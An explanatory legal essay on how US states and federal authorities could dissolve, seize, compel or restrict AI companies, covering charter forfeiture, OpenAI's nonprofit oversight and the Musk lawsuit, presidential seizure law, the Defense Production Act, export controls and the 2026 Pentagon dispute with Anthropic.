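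Ohio used this procedure against one of the country's most powerful companies in 1890, when its attorney general, David Watson, brought a quo warranto action against Standard Oil of Ohio. In 1882 the shareholders of Standard Oil of Ohio and dozens of related firms had handed their shares to nine trustees, including John D. Rockefeller, and the trustees then ran the whole group. The company argued that only its shareholders, not the company itself, had signed the agreement. The Ohio Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1892 because nearly all the shareholders had taken part and they had acted for the company's purposes. It ruled that the company had exceeded its powers by submitting to outside control in order to create a monopoly.

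The court nevertheless let the company keep its charter. Ohio law gave the state five years to seek forfeiture, and Watson had sued about eight years after the agreement, so the court only ordered the company to stop carrying out the agreement. The trustees announced that they would dissolve the trust, but this took years, and the same people kept control of the companies. New Jersey had meanwhile begun to let its corporations own shares in other companies. In 1899 the group reorganised under Standard Oil of New Jersey, which could legally do what Ohio had forbidden the trust to do. The group stayed under common control until 1911, when the US Supreme Court ordered its breakup under federal antitrust law. The shareholders received the shares of the 33 separated companies, and the government received none.

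Modern courts remain reluctant to dissolve corporations. In 2020 New York's attorney general sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association (NRA), a nonprofit with a New York charter, over its executives' spending. The NRA filed for bankruptcy as part of a plan to move to Texas, but a federal judge dismissed the filing. In 2022 the New York judge ruled out dissolution, which he called the "corporate death penalty". He found that the alleged harm was mainly to the organisation and its members and that lesser remedies could address it. The rest of the case went ahead against the NRA and the executives.

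### Who gets a dead company's property?

When a court or legislature ends a corporation, its property no longer has an owner. Under English common law, Blackstone wrote, its land went back to whoever had donated it, and all debts owed to or by the corporation disappeared. Its movable goods went to the Crown. The rule might have made sense for a monastery or a guild, but it would have left a business's lenders unpaid.

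American courts refused to apply it to business corporations. In *Bacon v. Robertson* (1855), a Mississippi bank had lost its charter in a quo warranto action, and money was left over after a trustee had collected its assets and paid its creditors. The Supreme Court gave the surplus to the shareholders. Under current Delaware law, a dissolved company continues to exist for at least three years to sell its property and settle lawsuits. It pays its creditors first, and its shareholders take whatever remains. When a charter is forfeited, section 284 requires the court to protect the rights of both groups.

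If Delaware somehow won forfeiture of Anthropic's charter, a court-appointed receiver would probably sell the model weights to the highest bidder, which might be Google or Amazon. A government that wanted the weights would have to bid for them. The investors could then put their share of the proceeds into a new Texas corporation.

An important exception came in 1887, when Congress, as part of its campaign against polygamy, dissolved the Utah-chartered corporation of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and directed federal officials to claim most of its property. The Supreme Court upheld this in 1890. Because a church has no shareholders with a claim to what remains, the Court held that the property went to the government, which had to use it for lawful charitable purposes close to the original ones. Congress returned what was left a few years later. The decision is old, and a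 similar law aimed at a church would face much stronger religious-freedom objections today, but it shows why the law treats a charity differently from a business.

### Constitutional rights against the creator

A business corporation also holds constitutional rights that it can use against the state that chartered it. The best-known source of this rule is a court reporter's summary of *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886). The case concerned a California tax that let individuals, but not railways, deduct their mortgages from the value of their property. The railway argued that this violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which promises every "person" the equal protection of the laws.

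Before the lawyers began, Chief Justice Morrison Waite announced that the justices did not want to hear argument on whether that promise extended to corporations, because they all thought it did. They then decided the case on the narrow ground that California had wrongly included the railway's fences in its tax assessment. The reporter, Bancroft Davis, put Waite's remark in the headnote, a summary printed above the opinion that is not part of the judgment, so the rule entered American law without any stated reasons.

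The Court gave a reason two years later, in *Pembina Mining v. Pennsylvania* (1888), when it described corporations as merely associations of individuals united for a special purpose. On this theory, a company's rights come from the people who make it up, who keep their protection when they do business together.

*Hale v. Henkel* (1906) combined this theory with the concession theory. A federal grand jury investigating the tobacco trust ordered Edwin Hale, an officer of a liquorice company, to produce a large part of the company's papers, and he refused. The Court held that a corporation has no privilege against self-incrimination, because it is a creature of the state, which keeps the right to check whether the corporation has obeyed the law. But the Court also called the corporation an association of individuals under an assumed name, and for that reason protected it from unreasonable searches.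 It found the order far too broad to be reasonable.

Although New Jersey had chartered the company in *Hale*, the Court allowed federal inspection because Congress regulates trade between the states. This gives the federal government a modest power over AI companies. A federal investigator with a properly limited subpoena can demand a developer's safety tests or internal messages, and the company cannot refuse because they would incriminate it.

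In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Court ruled five to four that the government could not stop corporations from spending their own money on independent political advertising. The majority relied on the rights of "associations of citizens". It also rejected the argument that the state can attach whatever conditions it likes to the benefits of incorporation, saying that the state may not require corporations to surrender First Amendment rights in exchange for those benefits. In dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens cited Marshall's description of the corporation as an artificial being and argued that corporations do not share the interests of human speakers.

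The theory that a company borrows its constitutional rights from its shareholders fits awkwardly with limited liability, which protects shareholders from the company's debts by treating the company as a separate person. The theory is more convincing for a family firm or a campaign group than for Anthropic, many of whose Class A shares will end up in index funds that hold them for savers who have never thought about the company. Courts still uphold these rights, so a state that chartered an AI company could not use the charter to make it give up free speech, due process or just compensation.

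### Why OpenAI was different

OpenAI's charter put it in a much weaker position than other AI companies, because it was a charity. The original nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., is chartered in Delaware, and its stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has directors but no shareholders, and the law dedicates its assets to its purpose. Its beneficiaries may number in the millions, so a public official, in Delaware the attorney general, has to enforce that purpose on their behalf. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general has a similar duty towards charities that operate or hold assets there, even if another state chartered them.

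By 2024 most of OpenAI's value lay outside its nonprofit. After creating a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, OpenAI moved all its employees there, along with what an OpenAI witness called "substantially all" of the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed. The nonprofit kept control of the subsidiary and a right to any profits left after investors received a capped return. OpenAI later proposed to end that control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to advise on whether the nonprofit would be treated fairly. Under pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. Jennings and Bonta then spent months negotiating the details.

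Bonta's terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October 2025. Jennings announced the next day that she would not object either. The nonprofit's power over the directors of the new public benefit corporation comes from a special class of stock, Class N, so new investors can dilute the nonprofit's financial stake without reducing that power. The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell its material assets or, with narrow exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors.

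The conditions require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, or order lesser steps to reduce a risk, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and can attend all the company's board meetings. One more director of the nonprofit had to be independent of the company's board within a year.

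The attorneys general also secured a continuing role. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the mission, a reduction in its own rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Bonta's office can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense, and the company's senior managers must be available to meet with the office every quarter. The agreement ends only if both sides consent. Delaware must receive advance notice of significant changes in governance.

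These terms have a gap, because the nonprofit's power over the company's directors and its right to approve major changes last only while it keeps its Class N stock. The agreement lets the nonprofit's own board decide whether to give up that stock, subject to the board's legal duties to the charity. California would get notice and could go to court, but the agreement gives it no explicit veto.

The consumer advocate Robert Weissman raised a more basic objection, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did try to use its power in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he was back within days and two of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. The episode supports Weissman's doubt, because the board's legal power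 to appoint and dismiss proved weak against staff and investors who wanted Altman back. A government that acquired the same power over an AI company could meet the same resistance.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried as a donor to enforce the charity's purpose. He sued in federal court in August 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust. The judge's January 2026 order, reproduced in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman*, sets out the undisputed facts. Musk had given about $38 million. In September 2017 he told the other founders to commit to the nonprofit or lose his funding, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. That November Brockman wrote privately that if they became a for-profit three months after promising otherwise, "then it was a lie".

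OpenAI first argued that a donor has no right to sue. Until 1964 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's Supreme Court also allowed suits by people with a "sufficient special interest", such as trustees. A California appeal court later let a donor sue a university foundation for failing to use a gift as agreed. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers followed that trend and allowed Musk's claim. OpenAI also argued that there was no trust because Musk had never specified a particular purpose for the donations. The judge left that question for trial. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025, when asked to block the restructuring, she had said the balance would tip towards Musk if the donations had created a trust.

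Ruwitch (2026) reports that the remedies could have included a payment of up to $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft to the nonprofit, and that Musk also wanted Altman and Brockman dismissed and the for-profit business dismantled. Musk had asked for the money to go to the nonprofit, and none of these remedies would have transferred anything to a government.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late, so they did not decide whether the founders had broken a trust. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Altman had sent Musk the terms of the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019, and Musk had answered neither. Musk said he would appeal to the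 Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

The verdict does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties to the case, and California's agreement with OpenAI expressly reserves all the state's rights. If OpenAI broke its commitments, Bonta's office could take it to court in San Francisco.

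Neither official has comparable power over Anthropic, which has never been a charity. Under Delaware law, only its shareholders can sue to enforce its directors' duty to weigh the public benefit. Shareholders of a listed company must hold at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to bring such a suit. A Delaware attorney general who thought Anthropic had betrayed its stated purpose could ask the Court of Chancery to revoke its charter under section 284, but would have to show sustained misconduct, as with any other company.

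## Could a US president seize an AI company without Congress?

Suing to revoke a company's charter is slow and would not give a president the company's technology. A president could instead issue an executive order, a written instruction to federal officials, directing a cabinet secretary to take over an AI laboratory the same day. President Harry Truman took over the steel industry this way in 1952, but the Supreme Court made him give the mills back.

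### The steel seizure

In late 1951, during the Korean War, the United Steelworkers union and the steel companies could not agree on a new contract. The government was controlling wages and prices to hold down inflation, so Truman sent the dispute to a federal wage board, and the union put off its strike while the board considered the case. The companies refused to grant the pay rise the board recommended unless they could raise steel prices by more than officials would allow. On 4 April 1952 the union announced a nationwide strike for 9 April.

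Truman could have used the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which lets a president ask a court to delay a strike for 80 days. But Congress had passed that Act over his veto, and the union had already waited longer than 80 days. Instead, a few hours before the strike was due, he signed Executive Order 10340, which directed Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and operate them. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep managing the mills for the government, and the workers stayed at their jobs. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again on 21 April, but Congress took no action.

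The companies sued. A government lawyer, Holmes Baldridge, told the trial court that only elections and impeachment limited a president's executive power. Judge David Pine ordered the government out of the mills, an appeal court suspended the order, and the Supreme Court took the case within days. On 2 June, less than eight weeks after the seizure, it ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that Truman had acted unlawfully.

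Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power must come from an Act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes allowed seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions and called the procedure in one of them too cumbersome for the crisis. While debating the Taft-Hartley Act, Congress had also rejected a proposal to let presidents seize plants in labour disputes. The government's constitutional argument relied on the president's general executive power, the duty to see that the laws are carried out, and the command of the armed forces. Black replied that command of the armed forces did not include the power to take private property at home to keep production going, and that this was a job for Congress.

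In dissent, Chief Justice Fred Vinson argued that a president could keep the mills running until Congress decided what to do, because American troops were fighting and Congress had approved the weapons programmes that needed the steel. Truman returned the mills at once, and the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days.

### Jackson's three categories

Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion than on Black's. Jackson sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the action falls in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend on events. Power is lowest when the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Such an action survives only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's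 control. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category, because Congress had made rules for seizing property and Truman had not followed them. The Court adopted Jackson's scheme in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), though it said that cases fall along a spectrum.

Suppose a president ordered the energy secretary to take possession of Anthropic's offices, computer accounts and model weights. If Congress had authorised this by statute, the order would fall in Jackson's strongest category. Anthropic could still demand compensation and object to how officials carried out the order, but it would have little chance of showing that the president lacked the power.

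Without such an Act, the government would argue that the seizure fell within the zone of twilight. Congress has never legislated on seizing AI laboratories, and the statutes the Supreme Court relied on against Truman dealt with factories and strikes. This argument would be strongest in a sudden emergency, such as if foreign agents were copying a dangerous model's weights and officials took over a data centre for two days to stop them. Several of the justices who ruled against Truman left open the possibility of emergency action. Justice Harold Burton noted that the case did not involve an imminent invasion or threatened attack, and Justice Tom Clark thought that a president could act in a grave emergency where Congress had laid down no procedure. The argument would be much weaker for a plan to run a laboratory as a national project for several years, because Congress would have time to vote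 on it.

The company would argue that the order belonged in the weakest category, because Congress has written seizure statutes with specific conditions and let the broadest of them expire in 1953. New legislation could strengthen the company's case. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would let the federal government block dangerous models. If Congress passed one of them without a power to take over the developer, a court could infer that Congress had considered how to control AI companies and chosen a milder method, as it did in 1947 when it chose the 80-day delay over seizure.

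A company would probably win such a case unless there was a real and immediate emergency, but winning might not restore its position. The steel companies waited two months and got back the same mills they had lost. Government engineers could copy an AI company's model weights within hours of entering a laboratory. A judge could order them to delete every copy, but they would still know what they had learned from studying the model. An AI company would therefore need a court order before officials reached its computers.

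### What the seizure statutes cover

Truman's lawyers had rejected using Title II of the Defense Production Act because it was too slow. Title II allowed the president to requisition equipment, supplies and the materials or facilities needed to make or run them. The need had to be immediate, there had to be no other source, and the government had to have tried every other way of getting the property on fair terms. A 1951 amendment required the government to take land and buildings through condemnation, the court procedure for eminent domain. Title II would easily have covered a data centre. It might also have covered model weights, because the Act's definition of materials then included technical information and processes. Congress let Title II expire on 30 June 1953. The Act's power to order companies to prioritise government work is separate and still exists.

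The other statute that Truman did not use is still law. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, now 50 U.S.C. 3816, lets the president place a compulsory order with any plant, mine or other facility capable of producing "articles or materials" for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. Congress must have authorised buying the goods exclusively for that use, the president must find that national security requires prompt delivery, and the government must tell the company that it is ordering under this section. If the company refuses or fails to fill the order, the president can immediately take possession of its plant and operate it to produce what the government needs. Executives who wilfully refuse face up to three years in prison.

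This is the most promising existing statute for a president who wants to take over an AI company, but it would have to be read very broadly. "Articles or materials" plainly covers shells and uniforms, but a court would have to decide whether it also covers model weights or an online service that answers questions. A special military version of a model would fit the requirement of exclusive military use better than the public version. The president could take only a facility "of such person", meaning the company that received the order, and a specialist developer that rents its computers may have little to seize beyond its offices. The government could instead place the order with the cloud company that owns the data centre, but that company might have no right to the weights stored there. Even after a successful seizure, the government would only possess and operate the facility for a limited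 purpose, and the shareholders would still own the company.

A parallel provision in Title 10 of the US Code, which covers the armed forces, dates from 1916 and applies only in wartime or when war is imminent. It lets the president order goods from a manufacturer. If the manufacturer refuses to comply or to charge a reasonable price, the president can seize any plant that makes arms or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", or that could readily be converted to make them. A chip factory fits this description. A data centre fits only if running a model counts as manufacturing. A judge might accept that in a major war, but probably not before one.

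Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close radio stations or put them under government control after proclaiming a war, a threat of war or another national emergency. The president has similar power over wire communication, but only after proclaiming a state or threat of war. The Act defines wire communication to include the facilities and services "incidental to" sending signals by cable. This covers a data centre's network links, so the government could take a model offline for its customers by cutting them. It is much harder to argue that the definition covers the processors that run the model, and the model's weights are neither a station nor a facility. The radio power would apply most directly to SpaceX, because its satellites are radio stations, but it would not give the government the Grok models that SpaceX also owns.

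### How seizure worked in the Second World War

The government seized dozens of plants during the Second World War, mostly to end labour disputes. In June 1941, before the United States entered the war, a strike stopped North American Aviation's fighter plant at Inglewood, California. President Franklin Roosevelt sent about 2,500 soldiers to reopen it, and the government handed it back within a month. Attorney General Robert Jackson publicly defended the seizure. Truman's lawyers quoted him on it in 1952, when he was a Supreme Court justice, and Jackson replied that as a judge he need not accept what he had argued for a client. He also said the cases differed because North American had been making aircraft under a government contract, in a plant full of government-owned machinery. An AI company that stopped work on a Pentagon contract would resemble North American more closely than the steel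 companies did, but Congress has since made rules that did not exist in early June 1941.

The Montgomery Ward case is the better guide to how courts read these statutes. Sewell Avery, chairman of the mail-order and department store company, refused to follow a federal labour board's orders on union membership, and in April 1944 two soldiers carried him out of his Chicago office. That December the government seized stores and warehouses in several cities under the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, which covered facilities for the manufacture, production or mining of things useful to the war effort. A trial judge ruled that selling goods by post was not production. An appeal court reversed the ruling by two votes to one, holding that production included distribution. The army returned the property in October 1945, and the Supreme Court threw out the case as moot without deciding the question.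 Since wartime judges treated a shop as a place of production, courts might well treat a data centre as one.

### Emergency economic powers

Presidents of both parties have used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 to impose sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He or she can then investigate, block, regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A Treasury blocking order freezes such property, so nobody can sell or use it without a licence, but the owner keeps title. In 2001 Congress added a power to confiscate property, but only when the United States is in armed hostilities or under attack, and only from foreigners who took part.

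AI companies have foreign investors, such as the Japanese firm SoftBank at OpenAI. A president who found a suitable threat could freeze SoftBank's shares. OpenAI's weights belong to OpenAI, an American corporation, so freezing them would need a broader reading of "interest". *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002) gives some support for one. In that case, a federal appeal court let the Treasury freeze the assets of an Illinois charity accused of supporting terrorism, because foreigners could have a beneficial interest in property that an American corporation legally owned. Frank Easterbrook wrote the opinion, and his account of the company as a set of contracts makes it natural to look past the corporation to the people behind it. But a charity that spends its money abroad is a much easier case than a company with a minority of foreign shareholders. Even if the government won, it would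 have frozen the AI company without acquiring it.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court made it harder to read the Act broadly. President Trump had used it to impose tariffs on imports from most of the world, arguing that the power to "regulate" importation included taxing it. The Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that the Act does not mention tariffs and that no earlier president had found the power in it. Roberts and two other justices also applied the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly grant any power of great economic importance. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. The Act also contains no general power to take ownership, and transferring a trillion-dollar company to the state is at least as large a step as imposing a tariff. A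 president would have a stronger legal case for using the Act to stop an AI company's dealings with foreigners, because its purpose is to block foreign transactions.

### How the White House clears new models

The US government already has considerable control over who may use the newest models, without having seized any company. The formal basis is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to set up a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials.

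Trump cited no particular statute for the order, only the Constitution and the laws in general. He did not need one, because a president can tell agencies to accept help that companies offer. Under section 3(c), this part of the order cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the arrangement could therefore have gaps if a major developer declined to take part.

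Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including foreign staff in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not screen out foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5.

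The department relied on two grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation under that Act also lets officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that goods or technology will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lawfare, a national security law site, considered export control a plausible basis on its face, and explained that a letter to one company takes effect immediately, without the public consultation required for a new rule.

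Mayer Brown found that the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and that its opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had advised that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought existing law did not cover it. A worldwide ban is also hard to justify when the risk comes from a few named countries. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog adds that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible, and that Anthropic could plausibly claim an exception for widely distributed software.

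An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeds the department's authority. The 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies, which makes such a suit harder. In Jackson's terms, the directive belongs in the strongest category if the 2018 Act covers remote use of a model. If it does not, the department has acted without authority from Congress, and the national security purpose may not be enough to make the directive lawful.

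The voluntary arrangement looks less voluntary after that letter. In July, CNBC reported, in an article republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that officials were deciding which companies could use new models, a choice developers had previously made. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. Forlini (2026) reported in August, in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that the detailed terms would stay private, and they were still unpublished in October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

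This seems a fair description of the pressure on companies, but no statute requires a developer to get the White House's approval before releasing a model. The current practice depends on companies agreeing to it, knowing that the Commerce Department could send them a letter like the one Anthropic received. This makes the practice hard to challenge, because a company that cooperates receives no order that it could ask a court to cancel. Hashim and colleagues say that one of the three bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would in effect turn the practice into law by requiring approval before release.

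The safety audits have even less legal force. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of leading technology companies announced an accord on voluntary standards that included independent audits, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported. The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, met the companies again on 3 December to set dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each committed to do by 31 December: hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and publish a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

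No statute or regulation backs either date, and the companies did not agree on when the auditors must finish. A company that hired no auditors by the end of December would break a promise but not the law. The administration could still retaliate, for instance by sending an export-control letter. It would then have to defend the letter in court as an export measure, and a missed audit deadline would be poor evidence that a model was about to reach a foreign intelligence service.

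## What can the Defense Production Act force an AI company to do?

The Defense Production Act lets a president make a company serve the government, whereas the export-control letter of June 2026 limited whom Anthropic could serve. Congress passed the Act in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began, and has renewed it many times since. Its seizure power lapsed in 1953, and none of its remaining powers transfers ownership of a company to the government. An AI company that received an order under the Act would keep its shareholders, directors and model weights, but would have to serve the government as a customer.

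### The powers that remain

The Act's strongest powers are in Title I. One lets the president put a government order ahead of a supplier's other work, which Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, calls queue-jumping. When an AI company's computers were busy, the military's requests would be processed first, but the military would get the same product as everybody else. This use of the Act is well established, and the Pentagon puts priority ratings on hundreds of thousands of orders a year.

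Title I also lets the president require anyone who can perform a contract to accept it. In March 2020 President Trump told officials to use this power to make General Motors build ventilators, which it had never sold. GM was already preparing to make them with a specialist manufacturer and did not go to court, so no judge had to decide whether the Act covers products that a company does not normally make.

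The broadest power in Title I lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he or she thinks necessary for national defence. The government used it during the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production, and it redirected vaccines and medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeal court, who found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the 1950s. Courts have therefore said little about its limits.

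A president might use allocation to reserve part of the cloud companies' data centres for a military AI project. This could hurt a developer that rents its computers, even if no official sent it an order. However, the Act lets the president control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting civilian buyers.

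The government has to pay for what it orders. Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for an AI company, but its executives would probably take the prison term seriously. The Act also protects a company that obeys from damages claims by customers whose contracts it breaks as a result.

Title III lets the government buy goods in advance, make loans and pay for new capacity when the market will not supply something that national defence needs. In October 2026 the administration announced up to $150 million of Title III money for oil refineries, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Officials have also used Title III to buy shares from companies that agreed to sell them, but it does not let them force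 a sale.

Title VII lets the government collect information from industry. President Biden used it in his October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to report their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but Title VII remained in force, so a later president could demand similar reports without a new law.

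### Supplying a model without limits on its use

On 24 February 2026, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. Anthropic's terms prohibited the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person making the decision. In an analysis published the next day, Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguished between two things Hegseth might demand: the existing model without the contractual limits, and a retrained model without the restraints Anthropic had built into it.

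Either demand raises the question that GM's ventilators left open, which is whether the government can force a company to accept contracts for products it does not ordinarily make. Baker notes that some federal agencies believe it can, but he thinks Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant that. A Commerce Department regulation, 15 C.F.R. 700.13, partly supports him, because it lets a company reject a priority order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". The major questions doctrine also helps the company, but only three justices applied it to Trump's emergency tariffs, and the Defense Production Act openly authorises the president to direct industry, which the tariff statute did not.

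If the Act covers only existing products, the question is whether Claude without the limits is a new product. The government would say it is the same model with the same weights, sold on different terms. Anthropic would say the limits are part of the service it sells, and that it offers nobody a version without them.

The regulation gives Anthropic a further argument, because a company can also reject an order from a buyer who will not accept its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Another part of the rule forbids a supplier to impose worse terms on a priority order than on comparable ordinary ones, but Anthropic could answer that its military terms were already looser than its commercial terms. These protections are weak because the Commerce Department can direct a company to accept an order that the regulation would otherwise let it reject. The company could then rely only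 on the Act itself, where the allocation power, with its language about conditions, arguably favours the government. Rozenshtein quotes Charlie Bullock, who has also studied how the Act applies to AI, as saying that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk".

Facts that emerged later in court make the government's description of the product more convincing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that the limits on military use were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them through its technology and could not see what the military typed into Claude. Removing them would have changed the contract but not the software. Anthropic's best reply is that its usage policy excluded applications for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready", much as a crane comes with a maximum load. The government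 would probably still win this point, because a buyer who ignores the maximum load has the same crane.

An order under the Act might not have given the Pentagon everything it wanted. Claude was already running on military systems, and Anthropic could not switch it off there, so an order would mainly have given the Pentagon legal permission for the two uses and access to future models on the same terms. It would not have stopped Claude from refusing requests. In 2025, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. A government that wanted a model to do something it was trained to refuse would have to demand changes to the model itself.

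### Ordering a company to retrain its model

A retrained model looks much more like a new product, so Anthropic would have a stronger case for refusing to make one. The government would argue that retraining is a service under the Act, because the Act's definition of services includes the "development" of a critical technology item. A court would have to decide whether Congress meant a priority system for factories to cover redesigning a product against its maker's wishes.

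Rozenshtein compares this with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused because Congress had chosen not to give the government such authority. The government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, which does grant a power to compel production, but judges might still hesitate to make a company build something that contradicts its product's design.

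Anthropic could also rely on the First Amendment. If a company's training choices are editorial, like a newspaper's decisions about what to print, forcing it to remove a model's objections to certain kinds of surveillance would compel it to express views it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some automated selection of social media posts is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. The government would reply that a military model answering officers on a classified network is a tool, and that nobody would take its output for Anthropic's opinions. That reply seems strong if the order covers only a model the Pentagon uses, but much weaker if it also covers the public version.

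A company that received an order would probably obey under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order. Courts sometimes suspend orders within days. But Rozenshtein doubted that Hegseth needed to win in court, since a credible threat might be enough to change a company's behaviour. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

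### How the Pentagon punished Anthropic

Anthropic and the Pentagon had worked together without much trouble before the dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had granted the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and had signed an agreement with it in July 2025 worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its usage limits with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to officials that Claude could not yet be relied on in lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not address the kind of surveillance AI makes possible.

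On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. At the meeting on 24 February he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and the Pentagon's partners. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

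Trump responded on social media more than an hour before the deadline, telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, though the Pentagon and similar agencies had six months to phase it out. He said he would use the "Full Power of the Presidency" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out. Hegseth then posted that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. Taken literally, this covered Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to the military and supply much of the computing that Anthropic runs on. If strictly enforced, the ban might have closed Anthropic, which a Title I order would not have done.

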